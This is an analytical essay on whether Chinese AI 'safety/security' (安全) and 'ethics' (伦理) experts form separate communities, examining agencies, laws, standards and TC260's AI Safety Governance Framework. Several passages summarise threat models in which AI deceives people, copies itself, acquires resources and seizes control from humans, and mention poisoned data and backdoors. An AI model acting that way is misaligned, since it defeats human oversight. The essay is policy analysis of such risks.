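# 安全 and 伦理 in Chinese AI debate, and whether safety and ethics form separate communities

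## The question and the background it needs

In the United States and Britain, people who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence often sort one another into two camps. "AI safety" means those who worry mainly about catastrophes in which AI systems help someone build a weapon or slip out of human control. "AI ethics" means those who worry mainly about harms that users, workers and citizens already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitative labour. The camps have a reputation for disliking each other. Chinese officials and scholars discuss the same dangers under the words 安全 (anquan), which means both "safety" and "security", and 伦理 (lunli), which means "ethics". The question is whether the Chinese experts who work under each heading also form separate, rival groups.

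A plain yes or no would mislead, for three reasons. "Community" is a loose term, and people who share a vocabulary don't necessarily share employers, journals or opponents. Chinese policymakers use 安全 for concerns ranging from software faults to censorship and national security, so an expert "on 安全" may have little in common with an American safety researcher. The divide between safety and ethics in the United States and Britain, the usual basis for comparison, is also less clear than its reputation suggests.

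### The quarrel over the pause letter

Both English-language fields grew out of older work on the ethics of technology and on safety engineering, and took shape from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Their quarrel reached a wide public in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technologies that could threaten human existence. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They listed four fears: floods of propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation.

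In support, they cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected within days. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The four also issued a joint response, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, a research institute that Gebru founded. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In a longer passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, they called the Future of Life Institute "longtermist", meaning it gives great moral weight to the far future. They also argued that talk of powerful digital minds is itself harmful, because it encourages people to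 trust a chatbot's output and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines.

So the two sides disagreed more about priority and blame than about which harms exist. In reply, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the signatories had also cited, argued that unlikely but devastating events deserve attention.

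Several of the people involved fit neither camp well. The four critics endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, in a statement quoted in Fox Business's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist, complained that existential risks receive "Hollywood-level attention" while other important risks do not. But the letter cited her paper on how present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war, which she and her co-author had published at a leading AI ethics conference. Gary Marcus, one of the first signatories, was worried about propaganda and about terrorists using language models, as Communications of the ACM reported. Later in 2023, Gebru signed a statement against AI harms alongside researchers from Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat's *Former White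 House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. That October, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter on "present harms and emerging threats".

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, describe "two overlapping communities" and say the usual binary picture is false. They documented the mutual grievances largely from the press, blogs and social media, where disputes are easiest to find. Research papers show more separation than open conflict. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4% of some 3,500 papers as disengaged from the other field and only 32 as attacks on it.

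### Five tests for two communities

The large question breaks into five smaller ones, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Separate vocabularies. Two communities usually have different names for what they do and different terms for what they fear. Words are the cheapest evidence to collect and the easiest to misread, above all in translation.
2. Separate institutions. These include ministries, committees, institutes, conferences and funders. The English-language fields already differ here: ethics has two main conferences of its own, while safety, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively to itself.
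3. Separate people. If the same professor sits on an ethics committee and signs warnings about loss of control, the boundary is at least open. A handful of prominent cases cannot show what hundreds of less visible researchers do.
4. Separate literatures. Here the evidence is who writes with whom, who cites whom, and whether authors take up the other side's arguments or merely mention them.
5. Open conflict. Members of one group publicly attack the other's priorities, motives or money, as happened in March 2023.

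A country can pass some of these tests and fail others. Heart surgeons and dentists have their own vocabularies, institutions and journals, but they don't feud. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call a version of this in AI "compartmentalized coexistence", in which the two groups share conferences and standards meetings but divide the work and avoid the hard disagreements. One group takes fairness, and the other takes alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Colleagues in a single department, by contrast, can fight in public for years. English-language AI research gives mixed results. The safety and ethics literatures are far apart, the people overlap somewhat, and the conflict is prominent in newspapers but rare in papers.

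A missing conflict is harder to interpret than a visible one. Agreement, indifference and reluctance to argue in public all produce the same silence.

Several Chinese experts signed the pause letter, the South China Morning Post reported in *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. One wanted to support the "AI-related security issues raised", where an American signatory would more likely have said "safety". Two Beijing research centres then surveyed 566 people online about the proposal and published the results as the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). About 33% backed some form of pause, 31% opposed one and 30% thought it would have no effect, but 90.81% wanted an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" to be mandatory for every large model used in social services. The researchers'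 summary of the comments grouped fears of unemployment and human extinction under a single heading, "concerns about safety and ethics".

This shows that at least one Chinese research group grouped the two words together where the American critics were separating them. It is weak evidence on anything beyond vocabulary. The questionnaire offered ethics, safety and governance as a single option, so no respondent could choose one over another, and people who answer an online survey about large models are not a sample of Chinese experts.

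### The Chinese actors

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* and the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, both from 2026, set out who does what in Chinese AI policy. Both address American readers ahead of planned government talks with Beijing. Sheehan warns that outsiders can barely see the turf wars between agencies, and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

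The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data, and leads the writing and enforcement of the country's binding AI rules. For years its work on AI focused mainly on political content. Over roughly the past two years, Sheehan writes, it has also paid attention to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The CAC also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission, which puts it close to the top leadership.

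The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on industrial uses of AI and co-signs the CAC's regulations. It also took the lead on ethics review, in which committees examine research projects, when the government finalised the AI review requirements as a regulation in 2025. The Ministry of Science and Technology had pushed for those reviews earlier, and expert committees under it wrote some of China's first AI ethics principles. Since a reorganisation in 2023, the ministry has concentrated on research strategy and advising the leadership. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps test for cyber vulnerabilities. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, is responsible for coordinating AI policy across ministries, though the government has never announced that role.

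Subordinate bodies do much of the technical work. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance. It publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures that reached version 3.0 in September 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, drafts standards and evaluates models. It has invited companies to register for its first 2026 round of 安全 assessments. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in the newsletter ChinAI, translates 安全 as "Safety/Security".

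State-backed laboratories, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, do their own research and testing. In July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory published a risk management framework for the most capable models with Concordia AI, an independent Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which dates from February 2025. Several institutions of this kind belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched that same month as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives as 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before safety and includes the term "research network". That term is more accurate than "association" because,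 according to the Asia Society, the network itself tests no models, although several of its members do.

Universities supply experts to nearly all of these bodies. Xue Lan, for example, is founding dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University and chairs a national expert committee on the same subject. Companies such as DeepSeek and ByteDance build the models, and must clear the CAC's registration and testing system before offering a generative AI service to the public.

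The Asia Society observes that China has no agency dedicated to evaluating frontier AI risk, meaning severe risk from the most capable models. The ministries divide their work by function (content, industry, science, intelligence), and a catastrophic risk can fall to any of them. So a separate safety community, if China has one, would have to be in the laboratories, institutes and universities.

### Which documents bind

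These bodies publish many documents about AI, which differ widely in legal force. Laws (法律) rank highest. Under the National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the congress or its Standing Committee adopts a law and the president signs the order that promulgates it. A bill normally goes through three legislative sessions, which takes six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer, a website on the Chinese legislature. China has no general AI law. Scholars have drafted versions of one, but these have no legal effect, as Legal 500 notes in *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Administrative regulations (行政法规) rank one step below laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, adopts them and the premier signs them.

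Most of the rules that AI companies face come from lower still. Ministries and other State Council agencies may issue departmental rules (部门规章), and NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) confirms that these are binding. Many are titled "measures" (办法). The congress has occasionally used that title for a full statute, so the issuing body is a better guide to a document's legal rank than its title.

Standards (标准) set technical requirements. Article 2 of the Standardization Law (*中华人民共和国标准化法*, National People's Congress, 2017) divides national standards into mandatory ones, which everyone must follow, and recommended ones, which the state encourages. Industry and local standards are always of the recommended kind.

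Guidance documents come last and have no legal force of their own. They include the AI Safety Governance Framework and the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which the Ministry of State Security issued in 2026 on the risks of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent with a lobster mascot. The manual passed a million views on one social network, as Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China #26*. Another Concordia AI briefing, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, covers a binding regulation that bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, and a non-binding 90-page TC260 report on the dangers of AI agents.

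The lower ranks can matter more than their status suggests. The CAC uses technical standards to specify the tests that models undergo before release, so a company that ignores a recommended standard may have trouble with a compulsory registration. Sheehan writes that TC260's list of risks now serves as the roadmap for new batches of standards. Companies don't have to address a risk that appears only in the Framework today, but it may later become part of a test they have to pass.

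## The meanings of 安全 in law and policy

安全 means being out of danger, whatever the danger is. It covers both protection against accidents, which English speakers usually call safety, and protection against people who mean harm, which they usually call security. A seat belt is a 安全带, and the Ministry of State Security is the 国家安全部.

### The compounds

Chinese writers narrow the word by putting another in front of it, and five of the resulting compounds turn up constantly in AI policy.

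The broadest meaning of 安全 is 国家安全, national security. The National Security Law of 2015 defines it as a condition in which state power, sovereignty, territorial unity, the people's welfare and sustainable development are relatively free from danger. The term covers very different worries. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) uses it for the risk that AI will help non-experts build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which an American would call a catastrophic safety risk. An essay in the *People's Daily* (June 2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, called AI a key variable affecting 国家安全 as a whole.

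网络安全 is cybersecurity, literally "network security". The Cybersecurity Law's definition covers accidents as well as intrusion and sabotage, so this compound, too, covers what English separates into safety and security. The Framework gives the typical AI example when it warns that AI can crack passwords, write malicious code and find software vulnerabilities. Since January 2026 the law itself has had an article on AI, which brings 伦理 (ethics) into the cybersecurity statute. The law professor Zhang Linghan writes in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障*, an essay on how to apply the revised law, that the article supports basic AI research and calls for better ethics norms, closer risk monitoring and new methods of 安全 supervision.

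Under the Data Security Law of 2021, 数据安全 (data security) means that data are both effectively protected and lawfully used. Because the definition includes lawful use, a company that trains an AI model on personal data without consent has a data security problem even if no outsider breaks in. TC260 listed this case.

内容安全, content security, is the policy name for content control. The Framework's item on "information and content safety", as the official English calls it, covers false information, discrimination, privacy leaks, infringement, and threats to national and ideological security. Writers also coin narrower terms. An article on generative AI in the trade magazine *Digital Economy* (2026) warns that poisoned training data and automated networks of fake commenters could damage 舆论安全, "public-opinion security".

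意识形态安全 (ideological security) means protecting the Party's official beliefs and its authority over public values. AI policy in English has no common term for it. Chinese lists of AI risks include it among technical items without comment. For example, Ma's (2026) report on a January 2026 cybersecurity conference in Chengdu, *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*, lists ideological infiltration as a new challenge of generative AI, between misuse of a model's capabilities and defects in the model, and soon followed by privacy leaks and deepfakes.

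Ordinary accident prevention often has no compound term. The Framework simply describes accidents in which a self-driving car or a diagnostic system makes a wrong decision, degrades or stops working, and someone is hurt.

### Xi's "holistic view" and the pairing with development

The breadth of 安全 in Chinese policy is partly deliberate. In April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's new National Security Commission, Xi Jinping set out the 总体国家安全观, usually translated as the "holistic view of national security". He named eleven fields that national security should cover, including political, military, economic, cultural, social, technological, information, ecological and nuclear security. The purpose of national security was to be the people's security, and its foundation was to be political security, which chiefly means the Party's hold on power. Officials have since added more fields.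 Under this doctrine, a new technology becomes a matter of national security if it affects any of these fields, and AI affects nearly all of them.

Zhang points out that Article 3 of the revised Cybersecurity Law now requires all cybersecurity work to follow the Party's leadership and the holistic view. She reads this as requiring correct political direction and correct guidance of public opinion as well as technical protection.

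Xi's 2014 speech also paired security with development, each as a condition of the other. In AI policy the pairing has become a set phrase, 发展和安全并重, "equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese government used it in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (*全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023), its main diplomatic statement on AI, and the CAC used it in that year's rules on generative AI. After Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, repeated the phrase and explained it with his image of AI as a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The *People's Daily* (December 2026) still calls 安全可控, "safe and controllable", a precondition of high-quality development.

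The formula gives no rule for cases where the two aims conflict, and both a cautious regulator and an impatient industrial ministry can quote it. But it does affect how people argue, because Chinese official language usually balances 安全 against 发展 (development), not against 伦理 (ethics). A professor who worries about runaway systems and a professor who worries about biased hiring software can both present their concern as a matter of 安全, and both have to persuade people who want to go faster. This is an inference from the vocabulary, which doesn't show whether the two professors cooperate.

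### The 2018 white paper

CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, made an early attempt to cover all of AI 安全 in its 2018 *AI Security White Paper*, dividing the subject into risks, applications and management. DigiChina published parts of it in English as *Translation: Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019).

They listed six kinds of risk. Cybersecurity risks were weak points and backdoors in networks and machine-learning software. Data security risks included leaks, tampering, and biased training data. Algorithmic security risks were design faults and decisions that no one can explain. Information security risks concerned the content that AI spreads. Societal security risks included structural unemployment, damage to ethics, and physical injury. National security risks were military risks and threats to the political system from AI's influence on public opinion.

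CAICT's team classified biased data, lost jobs and inexplicable algorithms all as 安全 problems. A reader from the American debate would expect ethics researchers to study the data and the jobs, and safety researchers to study the algorithms. The team also recommended dedicated AI ethics research institutes and "algorithmic ethics" to bring AI into line with human values, so ethics appears in the scheme mostly as a remedy for 安全 problems.

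CAICT counted AI as a tool of 安全 as well as a danger to it, and listed uses including intrusion detection, financial risk control, faster censorship of harmful content and the monitoring of public opinion. An English-speaking AI safety researcher would not call opinion monitoring a safety application.

Another white paper from 2018 suggests that Chinese experts could distinguish 安全 from ethics and privacy. More than thirty academic and industry organisations wrote the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization*, which a government standards institute coordinated. In the excerpts published as DigiChina's *Translation: Excerpts from China's "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization"* (2018), the three topics have separate headings. Under 安全, the organisations discussed systems that act without further instructions from a controller, with consequences that their designers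 can't foresee, and argued that a system's goals must match the interests and morals of most people. This is close to what English speakers now call alignment. They put biased university admissions under ethics, and the misuse of personal data under privacy. But they also connected safety to ethics, writing that regulators would have to consider "deeper ethical issues" to achieve real public safety.

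### The 2023 measures and the test before release

Both white papers were advisory. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023, are binding on companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out illegal content, prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and fair competition, respect the rights of individuals, and make their services more transparent, accurate and reliable. Article 17 requires a 安全 assessment and an algorithm filing from any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

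The Measures don't explain how to carry out such an assessment. TC260 did so in February 2024 in a technical document on basic 安全 requirements for generative AI services, which became a recommended national standard in 2025. Its appendix turns the five duties of Article 4 into 31 risks in five groups.

| Group of risks in the 2024 requirements | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, obscenity, harmful falsehoods |
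| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, privacy, reputation, use of a person's likeness |
| Unreliable output in specialised services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate answers, answers of no use to the person asking |

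The longest group covers discrimination, the standard example of an "ethics" issue in English. The first group includes violence and pornography as well as political content. Four of the 31 entries are catch-alls for anything else of the same kind. None of the 31 mentions weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. TC260 dealt with those in a general passage, with no numerical test, where it told providers to watch for long-term risks, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making biological or chemical weapons.

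The tests in the 2024 requirements are based on this list of 31 risks. A provider first checks the training data. Reviewers draw at least 4,000 items at random, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, that share must be at least 98%. The provider then writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every risk, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the rest. Testers put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

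The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. To pass, a chatbot therefore has to answer some political questions acceptably rather than refuse them all.

The provider submits its assessment when it registers the service. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes this step as a government security review.

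The quotas set the same minimum number of test questions for political content and discrimination, and lower minimums for commercial and individual harms. On paper, the most heavily tested part of generative AI 安全 is therefore a mixture of censorship and anti-discrimination policy. Officials may not weigh the two equally in practice. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, described the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content, though they also reported growing concern about loss of control.

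### One document in three kinds of English

These documents are also harder to interpret in translation, because translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" each time 安全 appears. TC260's own official English version of the first Framework is inconsistent in which word it uses.

The document's English text switches between "safety" and "security". The title uses "AI Safety Governance", but the first principle, on the first page of text, calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" and equal emphasis on "development and security". This reproduces a sentence from the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, where the Chinese is 安全 both times. Two lines later, the text refers to preventing "AI safety risks". A heading a few pages on reads "Safety and security risks", but the chapter describing those risks returns to "safety risks".

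The English translation sometimes uses different terms for the same measure. The body calls for "AI safety education", while the summary table at the end has "AI safety and security education". The section on emergency response refers to safety incidents, "safety and security incidents", and "AI safety hazards, AI security threats". An English reader could easily think TC260 was drawing a deliberate distinction between hazards and threats. Some of the choices do follow English usage, with "security" for computing infrastructure and supply chains and mostly "safety" for algorithms. Others look like inconsistencies, either between several translators or by a single one.

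State media translated 安全 differently again. When TC260 released the Framework in September 2024, China Daily (2024) called it a framework on "artificial intelligence security" that would create a "secure, reliable, fair and transparent" environment, where TC260's own English has "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent". Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), published on the central government's English website, used both words in one sentence, about managing the security of AI "to ensure safety".

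DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, translated both white papers of 2018, one as a paper on AI "security" and the other as a paper with a chapter on AI "safety". Both word choices suit the papers' contents. But a reader who searches English translations for Chinese views on "AI safety" will find the second paper and may miss the first, and counts of either word in translated documents reflect translators' habits as much as Chinese officials' concerns.

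### The minister's list

Senior officials still use 安全 in its broad sense. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an article on AI in a magazine that the CAC runs. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarised it as a demand for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Chen wanted closer coordination between government departments, stronger security reviews, a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, more research on chips and software, and faster work on AI-specific laws.

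He named six risks. A Chinese summary on the financial site JRJ, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), gives them in this order:

1. Hostile forces use generated text and video to spread political rumours, which threatens political, institutional and ideological security (政治安全、制度安全、意识形态安全).
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster. Chen cited two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, though as Martin notes he did not accuse anyone of using either against China.
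3. Foreign intelligence services gather secrets with AI, and Chinese users leak data by putting it into foreign AI products.
4. Certain countries monopolise the technology and restrict exports of it.
5. AI disrupts the governance of society. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data may amplify existing prejudice, companies may misuse personal information, no one may be clearly responsible for an automated decision, and laws and ethical principles lag behind.
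6. AI changes warfare.

The fifth item, which the head of an intelligence service listed between export controls and war, is in effect the agenda of the English-speaking ethics camp. The China Daily report largely obscures this because it mentions the lag in law and ethics but leaves out the prejudice and the misuse of personal data by those who run the systems.

Chen's six risks do not include loss of control. One day after his article appeared, the CAC released version 3.0 of the Framework, which Martin reports treats loss of control as a core risk. Chen and the standards committee both use the word 安全, but their lists of risks differ. Chen's ministry looks for enemies, and most of his risks involve one, while the committee also looks for faults.

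Chen placed his proposals under the 2014 doctrine. In Cowhig's English translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), the minister calls for the "unwavering" application of the holistic approach to national security, with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. A few lines later, he says AI should develop in a "safe" and equitable way, so Cowhig, too, uses both "security" and "safe" to translate 安全.

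### Whether one word makes one way of thinking

In the lists above, CAICT, TC260 and the minister all put biased algorithms and political subversion under one heading. This may seem to support a linguistic explanation for why safety and ethics never split in China. On that account, Chinese experts think about accidents, attackers and dissent as one problem because 安全 means both "safety" and "security".

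Like Chinese, German has one word for both safety and security, *Sicherheit*. German engineers use compounds to distinguish accident prevention from computer protection, and Chinese engineers do much the same. English has two words, but they don't settle where the boundary between safety and security lies. In February 2025 the British government made a political decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and announced that the institute would not focus on bias.

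Chinese writers also have several ways to make 安全 more precise. The suffix 性 turns it into 安全性, safety as a property of a system. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* lists 安全性 alongside reliability, controllability and fairness, so it treats fairness as distinct from safety. Writers can also add a phrase to distinguish a new field from an old one. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT (2026) contrasts AI 安全 with traditional cybersecurity and data security, saying that AI 安全 has more varied sources of risk, its defences are still experimental, testing is harder and established management methods fit it badly.

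Some researchers use narrower categories of 安全. Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, divide the risks of language models into 内生安全 ("inherent security"), for problems arising from a model's internal complexity, and 应用安全 ("application security"), for problems arising from its interaction with the outside world. This division does not match the English one between safety and security. At the Chengdu conference that Ma covered, the engineer Wu Jiangxing used 内生 for flaws in the underlying computers, of the kind that hackers exploit, and then discussed the false statements that language models produce with no attacker involved. English speakers would call the first a security problem and the second a safety or reliability problem, but Wu traces both to the way the machine is built.

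Chinese has a separate word for ethics, 伦理, and leaders use it. In his July 2026 speech, as quoted in a *People's Daily* essay (November 2026), Xi asked how 安全 can be guaranteed when algorithms take part in decisions, and then asked separately how governance can keep up when technology challenges 伦理. The chair's statement from the same conference, according to Xinhua, calls for new standards on 安全, industry and ethics, listing each separately. Xi also objected at the conference to stretching the concept of national security too far in AI. He was criticizing foreign technology restrictions, and the objection fits awkwardly with the holistic view of security at home, but it shows that a Chinese leader can dispute how broad the term should be.

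A simpler explanation for the merged lists is that each agency lists the risks it regulates. The CAC regulates online speech, data and cybersecurity, so its list of AI risks contains all three. In September 2026, a deputy director of its cybersecurity coordination bureau briefed reporters on five kinds of AI 安全 risk at the annual cybersecurity week (Jiemian, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026). If the Ministry of Science and Technology had held the event, it might have presented a different list under the same word. The word probably does make such lists easier to write, since no one has to justify putting censorship and software faults in one document, but that is a weaker effect than causing the lists to be merged.

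Word choice alone can't show whether safety and ethics form separate communities, because official Chinese is formulaic and collective. An official who writes 发展和安全并重 is using the required phrase, and an engineer who files a study of hallucinations under 安全 may be following the title of a grant programme. Neither choice shows whether the writer thinks that biased software and software that escapes human control have a common cause or deserve the same funding, or has read a paper by someone who works on the other problem.

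## One list of risks: the AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

A list of risks is firmer evidence than vocabulary because making one requires deciding which dangers to group together. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has published a list every September since 2024 in its AI Safety Governance Framework. All three versions include both biased algorithms and AI that escapes human control, but TC260 has changed where loss of control appears in the list from one version to the next.

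### The authors and their readers

The CAC guides the Framework, and bodies close to the CAC organise the drafting. TC260 led the work on version 1.0. CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, led the work on version 2.0 and involved AI institutes, researchers and companies, according to the official announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, and mentions research institutes and companies without identifying them. None of these organisers belongs to MIIT or the Ministry of Science and Technology, the two ministries behind ethics review.

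The contributors come from a wider range of organisations. In the acknowledgements of version 2.0, Sheehan and Singer found the most influential technical organisations close to the government, along with leading laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. A document like this would be hard to write if China had a safety community and an ethics community that refused to work together. But the acknowledgements are weak evidence of cooperation, since a contributor may have sent in one paragraph about chips and never met whoever wrote about discrimination.

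Compliance with the Framework is voluntary. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls version 3.0 a benchmark. Regulators may use it when they supervise AI products, and companies may adopt its recommendations to win users' trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, likewise classifies version 2.0 as voluntary guidance.

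Technical standards put the Framework into practice. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for these standards. By October, according to Sheehan and Singer, some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were already in effect. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the voluntary AI risk guide of the American standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster.

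They also ask whether the Framework is meant for foreigners. If it is, its passages on catastrophe could be diplomacy, written to please the governments that hold AI safety summits. TC260 publishes an official English translation of each version, and it presented version 1.0 as a way to carry out the *Global AI Governance Initiative*. But it released version 2.0 at the CAC's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, when it could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework is written mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. The best evidence for their view is the standards that followed version 1.0, which a purely diplomatic text would not have needed.

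### Loss of control as an "ethical risk"

The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), lists 26 risks, thirteen in each of two categories. Inherent risks (内生安全风险) come from the technology itself, such as opaque algorithms, poisoned training data and software backdoors. Application risks (应用安全风险) come from how people use the technology. TC260 divided these into four groups, called cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

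The framework sorts risks by where they start, so one harm can appear several times. It lists bias twice as an inherent risk, first when a developer's preferences or poor data distort an algorithm, and again when careless workers label the training data. It also lists bias twice as an application risk, first when AI generates discriminatory content, and again when organisations use AI to sort people by status or personality and treat them unequally.

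That last kind of discrimination opens the group called "Ethical risks", which has three entries:

- AI worsens social discrimination and widens the gap between regions that have the technology and regions that don't.
- AI disturbs the traditional social order by changing industries and people's views on employment, fertility and education.
- AI becomes uncontrollable in the future. It acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans.

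This grouping looks strange to a reader of the English-language debate. Critics of the 2023 pause letter thought that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from discrimination, but TC260 put both under one heading, along with falling birth rates. It listed the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons separately, among real-world risks, right after terrorism, gambling and drugs. American safety researchers usually mention such weapons together with powerful digital minds.

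The drafters gave no reason for calling loss of control ethical. A likely reason is that it didn't fit anywhere else. In 2024 they were describing a future possibility that involved no attacker or faulty component, and the ethical group already included the other large, slow changes to society. If so, the placement is weak evidence of how Chinese experts understood the problem.

The countermeasures support this modest reading. A table at the end of version 1.0 lists technical measures for every risk, but only two for the ethical group. The first is that developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and so on. The second is that operators of AI in government, critical infrastructure and public safety should have efficient emergency controls. TC260 assigned the first measure to discrimination, the second to loss of control,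 and both to the disturbance of the social order, which includes changes in views on fertility. It is hard to see how emergency controls would affect those views, or how controls in a government office would do much to stop an AI that copies itself and seeks power.

Elsewhere, Version 1.0 joins the two subjects more thoughtfully. In a single sentence, it advises developers to assess bias in models and to find reliable alignment algorithms so that "value and ethical risks" stay controllable. It also calls for ethics review standards and tells developers to hold such reviews from the time they first analyze what a system is for. It therefore treats ethics both as a kind of risk and as a procedure for reducing risk.

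### Jobs, weapons and self-awareness in version 2.0

In September 2025 TC260 added a third category, derivative risks (衍生安全风险). These arise from the spread of AI through society, and they need neither a defect nor a misuse. A model can work perfectly, in the hands of law-abiding people, and still put a million of them out of work. (At least one English summary credits version 1.0 with this category, which it did not have.)

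Loss of control moved into this category. The drafters wrote that no one can rule out a sudden leap in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, replicate, develop self-awareness and compete with humanity for control. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes this passage and several others from the same category. In one, the drafters warn that computing centres use up electricity, land and water. Another concerns products that imitate human company and make their users emotionally dependent. The drafters kept the entry on the traditional social order almost unchanged from version 1.0. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, also lists the amplification of bias and threats to education and innovation, which it calls ethical concerns.

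The passage on jobs is blunter than anything in version 1.0, which treated employment as a matter of changing "traditional views". Version 2.0 says that capital, technology and data are becoming more important, that labour is losing value, and that demand for traditional labour is falling markedly as a result. The Chinese state has its own reasons to worry about unemployment, so the passage need not reflect the concerns about exploitation that motivate labour scholars in the United States. Still, version 2.0 puts job loss, a present harm, in the same new category as a speculative catastrophe.

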